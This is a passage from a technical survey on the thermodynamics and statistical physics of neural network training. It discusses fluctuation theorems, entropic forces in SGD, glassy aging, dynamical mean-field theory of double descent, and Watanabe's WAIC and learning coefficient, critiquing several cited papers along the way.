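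Like the covariance identity, these theorems hold by construction for idealized posterior sampling, but their standard forms don't generally apply to ordinary SGD. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) derives both theorems for learning systems from the theory of Markov chains, without relying on physics, and finds that Crooks's theorem needs a condition that Jarzynski's equality does not. *Thermodynamic fluctuation theorems govern human sensorimotor learning* (2022) applies them to people adapting to a series of environments, not to network training.

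### Circulation after the loss has settled

SGD can drift in circles much as the walker does. With two weights and loss L = (x² + 3y²)/2, y returns to the minimum three times as fast as x. If the gradient noise in x and y has correlation c > 0, a kick tends to push both weights the same way, along the diagonal. Because y then decays faster, the weights return by a path closer to the x axis. A kick in the opposite direction produces the same loop rotated by 180°. Both loops run clockwise, so probability circulates while the overall distribution stays the same.

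For small steps and curvatures κ₁ and κ₂, the entropy production per unit of training time (1/η steps) is

(κ₁ − κ₂)²/(κ₁ + κ₂) · c²/(1 − c²).

In the example with c = 0.5, this is 1/3. The noise strength cancels out, so a larger batch narrows the distribution of weights without bringing it closer to equilibrium. The current disappears when noise and curvature share the same axes, even if the noise is stronger along one of them. Measured gradient noise is often nearly proportional to the Hessian, which may explain why Han and colleagues found only a small current in linear networks.

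Noise that changes with the weights can also drive a current. In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (2017), Chaudhari and Soatto made an assumption about the form of the current and derived that the motion circulates along contours of equal stationary probability, so a histogram of the weights does not show it. Huang and Deng report arguments that such currents help SGD keep exploring wide valleys.

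### A limit on what a network can learn

Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, proved that the entropy a network produces limits what it learns. Their network is a single neuron with N weights, which must memorize random labels of +1 or −1 for P fixed input patterns. Each weight feels a spring-like pull towards zero, a learning force that depends on the patterns and labels, and independent thermal noise. The neuron's answer is also random, with odds set by the weights. In units where k_B = T = 1, the bound is

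Σ_μ I(true label μ : predicted label μ) ≤ Σ_n (ΔS_n + Q_n).

The mutual information I is how much knowing the predicted label reduces uncertainty about the true label, on average. ΔS_n is the change in the entropy of weight n, and Q_n is the heat that the weight gives off, so the right-hand side is the total entropy production. The bound holds for any learning force that doesn't use the neuron's own predictions as feedback.

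A single weight trained on one label can learn at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units of information. Goldt and Seifert worked out this case for Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the input and the desired output agree. If a force of strength 3 comes on suddenly, the weight gives off 4.5 units of heat, more than six times the available information. If the force builds up over 100 time units, the weight gives off only 0.09 units. In large networks, Hebbian learning never reaches the bound, however slowly the force builds up.

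Goldt and Seifert (2017), in *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks*, extended the result to generalization. A fixed "teacher" neuron supplies the labels, and the information now concerns the label of a new input and cannot exceed the entropy production of a single weight. They proved this for networks with one weight and in the limit of infinitely many weights.

Nobody has made the bound quantitative for practical training, which Huang and Deng list as an open problem. One obstacle is that a step of SGD on a finite dataset can reach only finitely many points, and usually no mini-batch leads back to the starting point. The reverse path then has probability zero, which makes the entropy production infinite and the bound useless.

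Quantitative results exist for linear regression, but they limit the energy a computer needs to run SGD, not what the noisy motion of the weights can learn. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) applies Landauer's principle, under which erasing a bit takes at least k_BT ln 2 of energy. For a model with one parameter, almost all of the minimum energy for SGD goes to erasing the used data. At two 32-bit numbers per example, this is less than 2×10⁻¹⁹ joules per example at room temperature, far below what real chips consume.

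Kobayashi and Dechant (2026), in *Speed limits for information acquisition in stochastic learning dynamics*, derived an upper limit on how fast the weights gain information about the process that generated the data. For a model that fits a line through the origin, the peak rate per step is mH/σ², where m is the batch size, H the variance of the inputs and σ² the variance of the output noise. This equals the statistical information about the slope in m new examples, so the weights can gain no more information in a step than the mini-batch contains. If a model has several directions and can represent the target accurately, SGD acquires information along the steeper directions earlier.

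*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) argues that entropy production limits how efficiently a system learns in finite time, not which solution it can reach. The theory of entropic forces makes the stronger claim that irreversibility helps determine the solution.

### What finite steps add to the loss

The claim rests on a correction to the loss that appears because gradient descent takes finite steps. Suppose that a smooth flow, dw/dt = −∇L̃, passes through the same points as the steps. Over a time η, the flow moves the weights by

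−η∇L̃ + (η²/2)H∇L + terms of order η³,

where H is now the Hessian. The step itself moves them by −η∇L. The two agree to order η² if ∇L̃ = ∇L + (η/2)H∇L. Since H∇L is half the gradient of |∇L|²,

L̃ = L + (η/4)|∇L|².

For L = w²/2 and η = 0.1, one gradient descent step multiplies w by 0.9. Gradient flow for time 0.1 multiplies w by 0.9048 on the original loss and by 0.9003 on the corrected loss.

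Numerical analysts call this method backward error analysis. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, credit earlier machine-learning papers with the same term, including one by Barrett and Dherin. For SGD, they average the correction over mini-batches. With independent examples, this gives

(η/4)⟨|∇L_B|²⟩ = (η/4)|∇L|² + (η/(4B)) Tr C,

where C is the covariance of the gradients of individual examples. They call this quantity an effective entropy and its downhill pull an entropic force. It is not the entropy of a distribution over weights, but a penalty on large mini-batch gradients.

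### Choosing between equal minima

For example, the loss L = (uv − 1)²/2 has a minimum at every point where uv = 1, including (1, 1) and (2, ½). With r = uv − 1, the gradient is (rv, ru), so the full-batch correction is (η/4)r²(u² + v²). The correction is zero at every minimum, so it cannot favour one minimum over another once training has reached uv = 1.

The correction can still affect the route. Substituting the gradient into one step gives the exact relation

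new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (u² − v²).

A smooth flow on L would keep u² − v² constant, but finite steps reduce this imbalance whenever r is nonzero. Starting from u = 2 and v = 0 with η = 0.1, u² − v² falls only from 4 to 3.94 before the loss reaches zero. The weights (u, v) end near (2.04, 0.49), almost where the smooth flow would take them.

Gradient noise keeps the correction active at the minimum. Suppose the target for each example is 1 plus independent noise of variance s². Even when uv = 1, the mini-batch error then has variance s²/B, and the correction is

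(η s²/(4B))(u² + v²).

Along the valley uv = 1, this is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). At (2, ½) it is more than twice as large, so SGD drifts towards balanced weights. The exact relation still holds if the mini-batch error replaces r. For η = 0.1, s² = 1 and B = 10, the imbalance shrinks by about 0.1% per step, so it falls by a factor of e in roughly 1,000 steps.

Ziyin, Li and Ueda, in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), call this tendency the law of balance and use it to solve for the stationary distribution of a small two-layer model. The distribution depends on the initial weights. For example, if both weights are exactly zero, every mini-batch gradient is zero and SGD never changes them.

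### Balanced gradients and matching representations

The layers of a ReLU network can trade scale with each other without changing the output, just as u and v can. Ziyin and colleagues showed that the correction removes this freedom but still allows rotations. At a minimum of the corrected loss without weight decay, the mean squared mini-batch gradient must be equal in every layer, and the gradients of each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights must balance. Weight decay instead favors equally large weights, so training with it leads to a compromise between equal gradients and equal weights.

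They tested this on a two-layer ReLU network with MNIST images as inputs and noisy outputs from a teacher network as targets. During training, the imbalance between gradients fell together with the effective entropy but was unrelated to the loss. The imbalances also approached zero in four-layer linear and ReLU networks. These experiments support the predicted balance in small networks without weight decay.

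Another experiment is less convincing. Ziyin and colleagues found that gradients in a ResNet-18 grew after they cut the learning rate tenfold, and they state that only the entropic loss can explain this. But the network has normalization layers and they trained it with weight decay, so Defazio's balance between gradient and weight size also predicts larger gradients.

Their most ambitious result concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that different models come to represent data in similar ways. A layer's representation is the list of its activations for each input. Two deep linear networks can compute the same function with very different representations, because one layer can apply any invertible transformation and the next can undo it. Ziyin and colleagues proved that when both networks minimize the corrected loss without weight decay, in the limit of a small learning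 rate, every hidden layer of one matches every hidden layer of the other up to rotation and scale, even if the two receive differently transformed inputs. Replacing the correction with an infinitesimal weight penalty does not have this effect.

To test this, they trained pairs of six-layer networks on MNIST, multiplying one network's inputs by a random matrix. The representations became almost perfectly aligned for every pair of layers, in both linear and tanh networks. In smaller networks, strong weight decay destroyed the alignment, as predicted, while batch size made little difference. However, the MNIST experiment used Adam, whose separate step sizes for each weight also break the rotational symmetry that the theorem relies on.

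Pairs of vision transformers with up to 633 million parameters, trained on ImageNet, also had similar representations. This is weak evidence for the mechanism, because shared data and architecture could produce the same similarity. Developers also usually train large models with weight decay, which, according to the theory, should weaken the alignment.

The theory's more distinctive prediction is that SGD can be biased toward a sharp minimum, because the correction penalizes noisy gradients rather than curvature. One example is a two-layer linear network that copies two independent inputs of equal variance to two outputs. If the label noise is equal in both outputs, SGD should find the flattest minimum, where the trace of the Hessian is 8. If the noise variance in one output is only a hundredth of that in the other, the predicted trace is 18.7. The correction barely penalizes weights that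 feed the quieter output, so they can grow large and make the minimum sharper. In experiments on a two-layer linear network, the theory predicted the combinations of learning rate and noise imbalance at which training reached the edge of instability. A deeper ReLU network followed the same trend.

### The same term from irreversibility

*Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (Ziyin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) derives the term (η/4)|∇L|² from several measures of irreversibility. One measure is the difference between the starting point and the point reached by taking a step, then another with the sign of η reversed. For L = w²/2 and η = 0.1, this moves w from 1 to 0.9 and back to 0.99. To leading order, the difference is η²H∇L, which is 2η times the gradient of (η/4)|∇L|². Another measure repeatedly replaces each step with two half-size steps. Keeping the same path requires corrections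 of (η/8)|∇L|², (η/16)|∇L|² and so on, which add up to the same term. Both methods measure the error of a finite step, so their agreement with backward error analysis is unsurprising.

Ziyin and colleagues base a different measure on entropy production. The reverse of an SGD step usually has probability zero, so they add artificial noise of variance σ² to each step. The entropy production is then about 2η²|∇L|²/σ², which they multiply by σ²/(8η) to get (η/4)|∇L|².

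This match is weaker than it looks. The artificial noise corresponds to a temperature of σ²/(2η), and a step lowers the loss by about η|∇L|². Dividing this decrease by the temperature gives exactly the entropy production in the paper. The entropy production therefore comes from the ordinary heat of moving downhill. At a fixed temperature, it would remain even with infinitely small steps, whereas the correction to the loss would vanish. Both quantities are proportional to |∇L|², but the factor of 1/4 comes from the chosen normalization. The paper's principle that training favours paths with low entropy production therefore restates the penalty on large gradients.

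On a quadratic loss, all four measures agreed at small learning rates, as expected from the algebra. In a more informative experiment, a two-layer transformer was trained with Adam to reverse sequences of 16 tokens, with 5% of the target tokens corrupted. After 1,000 steps, training continued for another 1,000 with the learning rate raised fivefold, left unchanged or reduced fivefold. The squared size of the updates, divided by the learning rate, was lower at higher learning rates. The same was true for a small recurrent network, but in linear regression this ratio was higher at higher learning rates.

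Ziyin and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear networks moved to regions with less gradient noise. Another possible explanation is that a brief burst of large gradients after the rise kept later updates small, because Adam, at the setting they used, averages squared gradients over about 1,000 steps. Measuring the raw gradients would help distinguish the two explanations.

The theory predicts gradient balance, alignment that weight decay destroys, and sharper minima under uneven label noise. These predictions distinguish it from a general preference for small weights or flat minima, but they all follow from the corrected loss, which backward error analysis gives without thermodynamics. A test of the thermodynamics itself would need a quantity that the corrected loss does not determine, such as the circulating current. Motion down the slope of a fixed function cannot circulate, so the current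 depends on how the noise and the curvature are oriented relative to each other.

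## Response over time and the double descent of test error

The time-dependent fluctuation-dissipation theorem holds only in thermal equilibrium, so physicists use its failure to detect systems that are out of equilibrium. Early studies of how weights move over time compared network training with the behaviour of glasses. More recently, Li and Goldenfeld used a failure of the theorem to explain double descent (*Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, 2026). Double descent is a pattern often seen as a network gains parameters, in which its test error (the average error on new examples) rises to a peak where the network can just fit all its training examples, and then falls again.

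### Correlation, response and aging

For a network, the two-time correlation C(t, t′) is the average over the weights of w_j(t)w_j(t′), and the response R(t, t′) is the average change in a weight at time t, per unit of a brief kick to that weight at time t′. In equilibrium both depend only on the delay τ = t − t′, so the theorem from the first section becomes

R(τ) = −(1/T) dC(τ)/dτ.

For example, in Langevin motion in a bowl of curvature κ, the effect of a kick fades as exp(−κτ), and the correlation is (T/κ)exp(−κτ). Differentiating the correlation with respect to τ and dividing by −T gives the response, exp(−κτ).

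To test the theorem, we can add up the response over the delay and plot the total against the correlation. In equilibrium the plot is a straight line with slope −1/T. If the theorem fails, physicists often still use the slope to define an effective temperature, which may differ between short and long delays.

A suddenly cooled glass shows a more obvious departure from equilibrium, called aging. It keeps changing, but ever more slowly. To detect aging in a network, we can compare the weights at a waiting time t_w with the weights at t_w + t. In a stationary state, the distance between them depends only on t, whereas in an aging system the time needed to move a given distance grows with t_w.

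### Training compared with a glass

Training a network from random weights resembles suddenly cooling a liquid, because in both a large disordered system moves from a random state toward lower loss or energy under some noise. *Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi et al., 2018) tested whether the two slow down for the same reason. The study trained four networks on image datasets at fixed learning rates, including a convolutional network with about 60,000 weights and a ResNet-18 with about 20 million. It measured the mean squared distance the weights moved between times t_w and t_w + t.

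At first the loss barely changed, and the distance did not depend on the waiting time t_w. The weights then aged while the loss fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time. Aging stopped once the training loss was close to zero. After that, the curves for different waiting times coincided when divided by the strength of the gradient noise, as expected if the weights diffuse along the bottom of the landscape. The ResNet-18 runs were too short to show this last stage clearly.

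Aging can come from barriers between minima or from directions so flat that the gradient hardly moves the weights. Baity-Jesi and colleagues concluded that flat directions were responsible. The networks reached nearly zero loss, which would have taken exponentially long if they had needed to cross large barriers. The distance curves also lacked the plateau that trapping in a local minimum would produce, and the same aging appeared in a very wide network of a type thought to have no barriers. Flat directions also slow the standard glass model that the team used for comparison, but that model remains stuck at high energy. A network behaved like a glass only when the team cut its hidden layer from 10,000 units to 10, so that it could no longer fit CIFAR-10. Its loss then levelled off above zero, and the plateau appeared in its distance curves.

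Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, also found mixed evidence of glassy behaviour in networks trained with Langevin dynamics on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks showed aging at low temperatures, but their relaxation times did not diverge at any nonzero temperature, and there was no sign of caging, the trapping of a particle by its neighbours in a glass. Huang and Deng add that the older theory likening loss surfaces to spin glasses (magnets with random interactions) assumes an independence between variables that nobody has verified in practical networks.

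### From many weights to one

These studies measured how the weights move but not how they respond to a perturbation. Dynamical mean-field theory can calculate both for large random systems by replacing many interacting weights with a single typical one. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026) derive it in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* by adding one more variable, h, to a large system in which every variable weakly affects every other.

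The existing variables affect h in two ways. Their many small, independent pushes add up to Gaussian noise u(t), whose correlation over time is C(t, t′). In addition, h slightly disturbs each of them, and they pass the disturbance back later. The sum of these echoes depends on the response R. For symmetric random interactions, the result is

dh/dt = u(t) + ∫ R(t, t′)h(t′) dt′,

where the integral runs over earlier times. Since h is no different from the other variables, the C and R calculated from this equation must equal the C and R that went into it. This condition determines both functions, and the description becomes exact as the number of variables goes to infinity.

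In a linear system, the response is also an average over the curvatures κ of the landscape:

R(τ) = average of exp(−κτ).

As with learning-rate decay, a wide spread of curvatures can turn this average into a power law, so relaxation can be slow even without a barrier. A direction with exactly zero curvature contributes a response that never decays.

Mignacco and Urbani (2021), in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used the theory to measure the effective temperature of SGD. They trained a one-layer network to separate two overlapping clouds of Gaussian data. When the network could not classify every training example correctly, SGD reached a stationary state, and the plot of total response against correlation was a straight line. With six examples per weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a tenth of the examples in each batch, the line's slope gave an effective temperature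 of 0.015. When the network could fit all the examples, the gradient noise vanished and the temperature fell to zero.

The temperature rose with the learning rate, as it does when η/B is used as the temperature. But as the batch size grew, the temperature first rose and then fell, which Mignacco and Urbani found surprising. This is probably because their update sums the gradients of the selected examples instead of averaging them. If each example enters a batch with probability b, the variance of this sum is proportional to b(1 − b), which is zero at b = 0 and b = 1 and positive in between. Averaging the gradients would divide the variance by b², so it would fall steadily as b grew.

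The straight line shows that one temperature describes all delays in this problem, but it doesn't establish thermal equilibrium. Mignacco and Urbani also studied a variant of SGD in which examples stay in the batch for some time. The plot for this variant was curved at short delays and became straight only after the batch had changed.

### Double descent in linear regression

Li and Goldenfeld applied dynamical mean-field theory to a linear "student" with d weights, trained on N examples from a linear "teacher" of the same size. The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, the teacher's weights have mean square r, and the labels contain noise of variance D. Each example enters a mini-batch with probability γ, and the learning rate is very small. The important quantity is α = d/N, the number of weights per example. The student can fit every example exactly once α reaches 1, the interpolation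 threshold.

The theory gives a closed equation for the response. With R̂(s) = ∫ exp(−sτ)R(τ) dτ over all positive delays,

sR̂ = 1 − (1/α) · γR̂/(1 + γR̂).

As s goes to zero, R̂ approaches the total response, or susceptibility, χ, and sR̂ approaches the long-time limit of R(τ). If χ is finite, the left-hand side vanishes and γχ = α/(1 − α), which is positive only for α < 1. For α > 1, R̂ must diverge, and the response settles at 1 − 1/α instead of decaying.

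We can also find this level by counting directions. N examples constrain N combinations of the weights and leave d − N of the d directions flat, a fraction 1 − 1/α. The gradient of each example is proportional to its input, so neither the descent nor the mini-batch noise can move the weights along a flat direction. A kick along a flat direction therefore never decays, and the weights keep their initial position along it.

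Below the threshold, the final test error is

D(γχ + 1) = D/(1 − α).

The susceptibility appears in the test error because the same curvatures control how far a field and label noise move the weights. Along a direction of curvature κ, label noise exerts a random force of variance Dκ. The displacement is the force divided by κ, so its variance is D/κ. The average of 1/κ over all directions is γχ, so the displacements contribute Dγχ to the test error, and the noise in the new labels adds D. The test error diverges at α = 1 because some curvatures approach zero there.

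Above the threshold, it is

C₀(α − 1)/α + Dα/(α − 1),

where C₀ is the mean squared distance between the student's starting weights and the teacher's weights. For a student that starts at zero, C₀ = r. The training error is D(1 − α) below the threshold and zero above it. The table gives the values for D = r = 1 and a zero start, with curvatures for the full training set.

| α | γχ | Final level of the response | Smallest nonzero curvature | Training error | Test error |
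|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 2 | infinite | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | infinite | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 | 2.01 |

At α = 0.9 the student fits its training data better than at α = 0.5, but its test error is five times as high. Li and Goldenfeld checked the formulas by training students on 1,000 examples with γ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, averaging over ten runs. The training and test errors closely matched the theory, both during training and at the end. The simulated model is the one the theory solves, so this agreement confirms the calculation and shows that 1,000 examples are enough for the infinite-size limit to be accurate, but it provides no evidence about other networks.

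### What random-matrix theory had already given

Much of this was already known. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), Hastie, Montanari and colleagues derived the double descent of test error for the smallest weight vector that fits all the data, which is the solution gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. They used random-matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of large random matrices.

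Li and Goldenfeld present their treatment of the full training process, with arbitrary starting weights, as an advance over static analyses of this kind. But Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, had already derived the test error over training time for random starting weights. In the notation used here, their formula is

test error at time t = D + average of [C₀ exp(−2κt) + (D/κ)(1 − exp(−κt))²],

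where the average is over all directions. The first term in the brackets is the remaining distance from the teacher, and the second is the error from fitting label noise. Along a flat direction, the first term keeps its starting value C₀ and the second is zero. The formula therefore gives both of Li and Goldenfeld's final test errors. Advani and Saxe called the flat directions a frozen subspace and pointed out that the starting weights can have a lasting effect there.

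Advani and Saxe's formula also explains why the peak takes time to develop. Directions with small nonzero curvature add the most to the test error, but the network learns them most slowly, so stopping early avoids much of the error. At α = 1, Li and Goldenfeld find that the test error grows as 0.66D√(γt) and never levels off. Averaging Advani and Saxe's formula over the known distribution of curvatures gives the same law and coefficient.

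Li and Goldenfeld describe the region around the threshold as a phase transition. If we multiply the test error by |1 − α| and plot it against (1 − α)²γt/4, the curves for different α fall on a single curve near the threshold. Simulations with 10,000 examples confirmed this. The time needed to settle grows as 1/(1 − α)², so a student at α = 0.99 needs about 100 times as long as one at α = 0.9. They also found that weight decay λ limits the peak to a height proportional to 1/√λ when the decay is weak, so decay 100 times weaker gives a peak ten times as high.

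### Does the theorem fail at the threshold?

Li and Goldenfeld also argue that training passes from equilibrium to nonequilibrium at α = 1. They find that the fluctuation-dissipation theorem holds below this threshold, with a temperature of C₀/2 (0.5 in the example), and that it fails above the threshold because part of the response is permanent.

A temperature that depends on the starting weights is odd, because a system's behavior in equilibrium doesn't depend on where it started. The derivation takes the limit of small learning rates, where mini-batch noise disappears and the weights come to rest, so below the threshold there are no lasting fluctuations to compare with the response. It instead uses the part of the correlation that comes from the starting position and assumes that this part depends only on the difference between the two times. But for noiseless descent in a quadratic bowl,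 this part depends on the sum of the two times, as Bordelon and Pehlevan show for a similar linear system.

Li and Goldenfeld obtain the formula for Langevin motion in the same bowl with constant white noise of strength C₀. That process has temperature C₀/2 and obeys the theorem, but their training followed a different process. At the learning rate of their simulations, real mini-batch noise would keep the weights moving slightly. By a small-step estimate, this noise contributes only about 0.01 of the test error of 2 at α = 0.5.

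A permanent response also doesn't prove that a system is out of equilibrium. A pollen grain pushed through water stays displaced because nothing pulls it back, yet Einstein's relation holds. Li and Goldenfeld use a form of the theorem that requires a stationary correlation, which a grain that can wander without limit doesn't have. The failure of this form above α = 1 indicates flat directions rather than aging or a circulating current.

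The comparison with superconductors also adds little information beyond the count of flat directions. A current in a superconductor persists without a voltage because nothing slows it, and a displaced weight stays where it is because no gradient acts on it. The response functions have the same form at low frequencies, with 1 − 1/α in place of the superconducting fraction of the electrons, but this form appears whenever nothing opposes a displacement or a current.

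### Does memory of the start explain benign overfitting?

In benign overfitting, a network fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well. Li and Goldenfeld attribute this to broken ergodicity. A system is ergodic if it eventually explores all the states open to it, but an overparameterized student stays in a subspace fixed by its starting weights. They argue that this confinement keeps the student from fitting noise and improves generalization as α grows.

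Part of this is right. The student can fit noise only in the N directions that the examples constrain, no matter how many weights it has. The curvatures in these directions also move away from zero as α increases, so the same label noise displaces the weights less. Advani and Saxe had already given both reasons.

But the memory itself has a cost. If m = 1 − 1/α is the fraction of frozen directions, the test error above the threshold is

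C₀m + D/m.

The second term falls as m grows, but the first rises, because the student learns nothing about the teacher along frozen directions. With D = r = 1, the total never drops below 2, the error of a student that always predicts zero. With a stronger signal, the error does descend a second time. For r = 10 and D = 1, it falls to 6.3 at α ≈ 1.46, then rises towards 11, again the error of always predicting zero. Even the minimum is far above the noise level of 1, so the model shows double descent but hardly benign overfitting.

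Random starting weights with variance 1 double C₀ in the original example and raise the test error at α = 2 from 2.5 to 3. Weight decay removes the dependence on the starting weights, because it shrinks the weights along flat directions too. With full batches and λ = 1, Li and Goldenfeld's own formula gives a test error of 1.78 at α = 2. Generalization therefore improves when the final weights don't depend on the starting weights, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that broken ergodicity causes good generalization.

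With weight decay, the regularized loss has only one minimum, which conflicts with Li and Goldenfeld's suggestion that mini-batch noise also helps by moving the student from sharp minima to flatter ones. In their formula for the final error, γ appears only through the ratio λ/γ. Using half the examples at each step halves the average pull of the data but leaves weight decay unchanged, so it has the same effect as doubling the weight decay, which can raise or lower the test error.

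### Beyond linear regression

Li and Goldenfeld expect the behaviour near the threshold to be similar in many kinds of network, but they leave the question to future work. They also suggest that related scaling laws may hold in physical learning machines. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues, 2025) reports double descent in such machines.

Advani and Saxe provide the best evidence that frozen directions have a wider role. If the first layer of a network is random and fixed, training the second layer is linear regression on the hidden units. When there are more hidden units than examples, the surplus directions are frozen exactly as before. Advani and Saxe also trained fully nonlinear students on data from nonlinear teachers. Training for too long did the most harm when the size of the student matched the number of examples. Simulations on MNIST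 showed the same qualitative pattern.

In a network that learns its features, flat directions can change as the weights move, so the initial weights need not have a permanent effect. In the overparameterized networks of Baity-Jesi and colleagues, the weights kept diffusing after the training loss was close to zero, whereas the weights of a linear student above the threshold would have stopped.

The simple link between test error and susceptibility is also unlikely to hold in general. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that it already fails for random-feature models, which are linear regressions on fixed random features. In these models, the curvatures, and hence the response, do not determine the test error over time, so one must calculate the correlation function separately. Two linear systems with identical spectra, and therefore identical responses, can even have different loss curves, with the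 loss falling steadily in one and rising and falling in the other.

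## Estimating generalization error from posterior fluctuations

The link between susceptibility and test error in linear regression has a more general counterpart for Bayesian models, which predict by averaging the probabilities given by all networks in the posterior. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, explains how to estimate the gap between a Bayesian model's training and test loss without test data, using only how much the log-probability of each training example fluctuates across the posterior.

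### Removing one example

Let ℓᵢ(w) be the log-probability that a network with weights w gives to training example i. The Bayesian model's training loss on this example is −log⟨exp(ℓᵢ)⟩. For a fair test, we should instead predict the example from the posterior for the other n − 1 examples. At β = 1, removing the example divides the posterior probability of each network by exp(ℓᵢ), up to normalization, and the loss becomes log⟨exp(−ℓᵢ)⟩. For small fluctuations, the two losses are approximately

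with the example: −⟨ℓᵢ⟩ − ½Var[ℓᵢ]

without the example: −⟨ℓᵢ⟩ + ½Var[ℓᵢ]

The difference is Var[ℓᵢ], which is also the size of the response to removing the example, by the covariance identity. The third-order terms in the two expansions are equal, so they cancel too.

Watanabe calls the sum of these variances the functional variance, V = Σᵢ Var[ℓᵢ]. Adding its average to the training loss gives the widely applicable information criterion, or WAIC:

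WAIC = training loss + V/n.

At other temperatures, V is multiplied by β. Watanabe proved that, averaged over training sets, WAIC equals the test loss up to an error that vanishes faster than 1/n. Under the theorem's conditions, this holds even when many weight settings give the same predictions, as in neural networks.

We can check the size of the correction by estimating the mean of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 from n measurements xᵢ, whose average is x̄. With a flat prior, the posterior variance of the mean is 1/n. Shifting the mean by a small amount δ from x̄ changes ℓᵢ by about (xᵢ − x̄)δ, so Var[ℓᵢ] is about (xᵢ − x̄)²/n. These variances sum to about 1, so one well-determined parameter adds about 1/n to the gap between training and test loss.

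### Two constants for the excess loss

To compare models, we can measure each model's excess loss over that of its best possible weights. We subtract the expected loss of those weights on new data to get the test excess, and their loss on the training examples to get the training excess. At β = 1 and large n, two constants determine the average test and training excesses: the learning coefficient λ and the singular fluctuation ν, which is half the average functional variance.

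A model is regular if the best weights are unique and the loss curves upwards in every direction around them. If a regular model with d parameters can represent the true distribution, λ and ν both equal d/2. With 10 parameters, both are 5. The first column of numbers below uses these values and 1,000 examples.

| Average quantity | Formula | Regular: 10 parameters, 1,000 examples | Regular: 18 parameters, 200 examples | Measured: 18-weight network, 200 examples |
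|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test excess | λ/n | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.0264 |
| Training excess | (λ − 2ν)/n | −0.005 | −0.045 | −0.0511 |
| WAIC correction, V/n | 2ν/n | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0789 |

The last column comes from Watanabe's own experiment. The network had three hidden tanh units, though one was enough to produce the targets. For each of 100 training sets, Watanabe drew 2,000 weight vectors from the posterior with the Metropolis method. The measured test excess averaged 0.0264, compared with 0.0278 predicted by WAIC and 0.045 predicted by counting parameters. The estimated constants were λ ≈ 5.6 and ν ≈ 7.9, both below the regular value of 9.

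The older deviance information criterion failed badly, averaging −35. It uses the loss at the posterior mean of the weights. But reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit leaves the network's output unchanged, so averaging the weights of two equally good networks can give a network that outputs zero.

WAIC is less reliable for a single training set than it is on average. Watanabe proved that the test excess and the leave-one-out excess add up to nearly 2λ/n on every large training set, so when one is unusually high, the other is unusually low. In the experiment, the correlation between WAIC and the test excess was −0.87, so training sets with an unusually low WAIC tended to produce models with an unusually high test loss.

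### Bayesian prediction on the training distribution

These theorems concern predictions averaged over the posterior, not the prediction of one network trained by SGD. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, draws the same distinction. The distinction matters because, as Watanabe notes, the best-fitting weight vector can generalize much worse than the Bayesian average when the model is not regular.

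The new examples must also come from the same distribution as the training data. Two models can have the same λ, ν and test loss yet behave differently on inputs that almost never occur in training. WAIC therefore cannot rule out harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

The remaining assumptions are harder to satisfy for large networks. The proof restricts the weights to a bounded region and lets n grow while the model size stays fixed, whereas many networks have more weights than training examples. If the model cannot represent the true distribution and has many equally good solutions, the theorem needs a further condition that sometimes fails. Language models are probably in this situation.

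### The learning coefficient as a heat capacity

The learning coefficient λ also determines how quickly the volume of weights with excess loss below ε shrinks as ε decreases. This volume scales as ε^λ, apart from possible logarithmic factors.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the allowed weights form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1, half the number of parameters. For the loss w⁴, they form an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shortens this interval by a factor of 10, compared with 100 for the loss w². *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) interprets λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the allowed loss halves.

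A direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. For the loss (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing, so λ is 1/2 even though there are two parameters. Neural networks have many such directions. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. If two units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Counting parameters includes these directions, so it overstates λ. The number of such directions also depends on the data, since a simpler target can leave more of the network unused.

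To connect λ with temperature, let L be the loss above its minimum and Z(β) = ∫ exp(−nβL) π(w) dw. Adding up the volume at each level of loss gives Z ∝ (nβ)^(−λ) when nβ is large. Differentiating log Z with respect to β then gives

⟨nL⟩ = λ/β and Var[nL] = λ/β²,

so

β²Var[nL] = λ.

If nL is treated as the energy, the left-hand side is the heat capacity in units of k_B. The value d/2 for a regular model then follows from the equipartition theorem, because each of the d quadratic directions contributes 1/2. A quartic direction contributes 1/4.

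The heat capacity uses the variance of the total loss, whereas the functional variance is the sum of the variances of the individual examples' losses. In the regular model with 10 parameters, the heat capacity is 5 and the functional variance is 10. They differ because the examples' gradients cancel at the minimum, so the fluctuations they cause cancel in the total loss.

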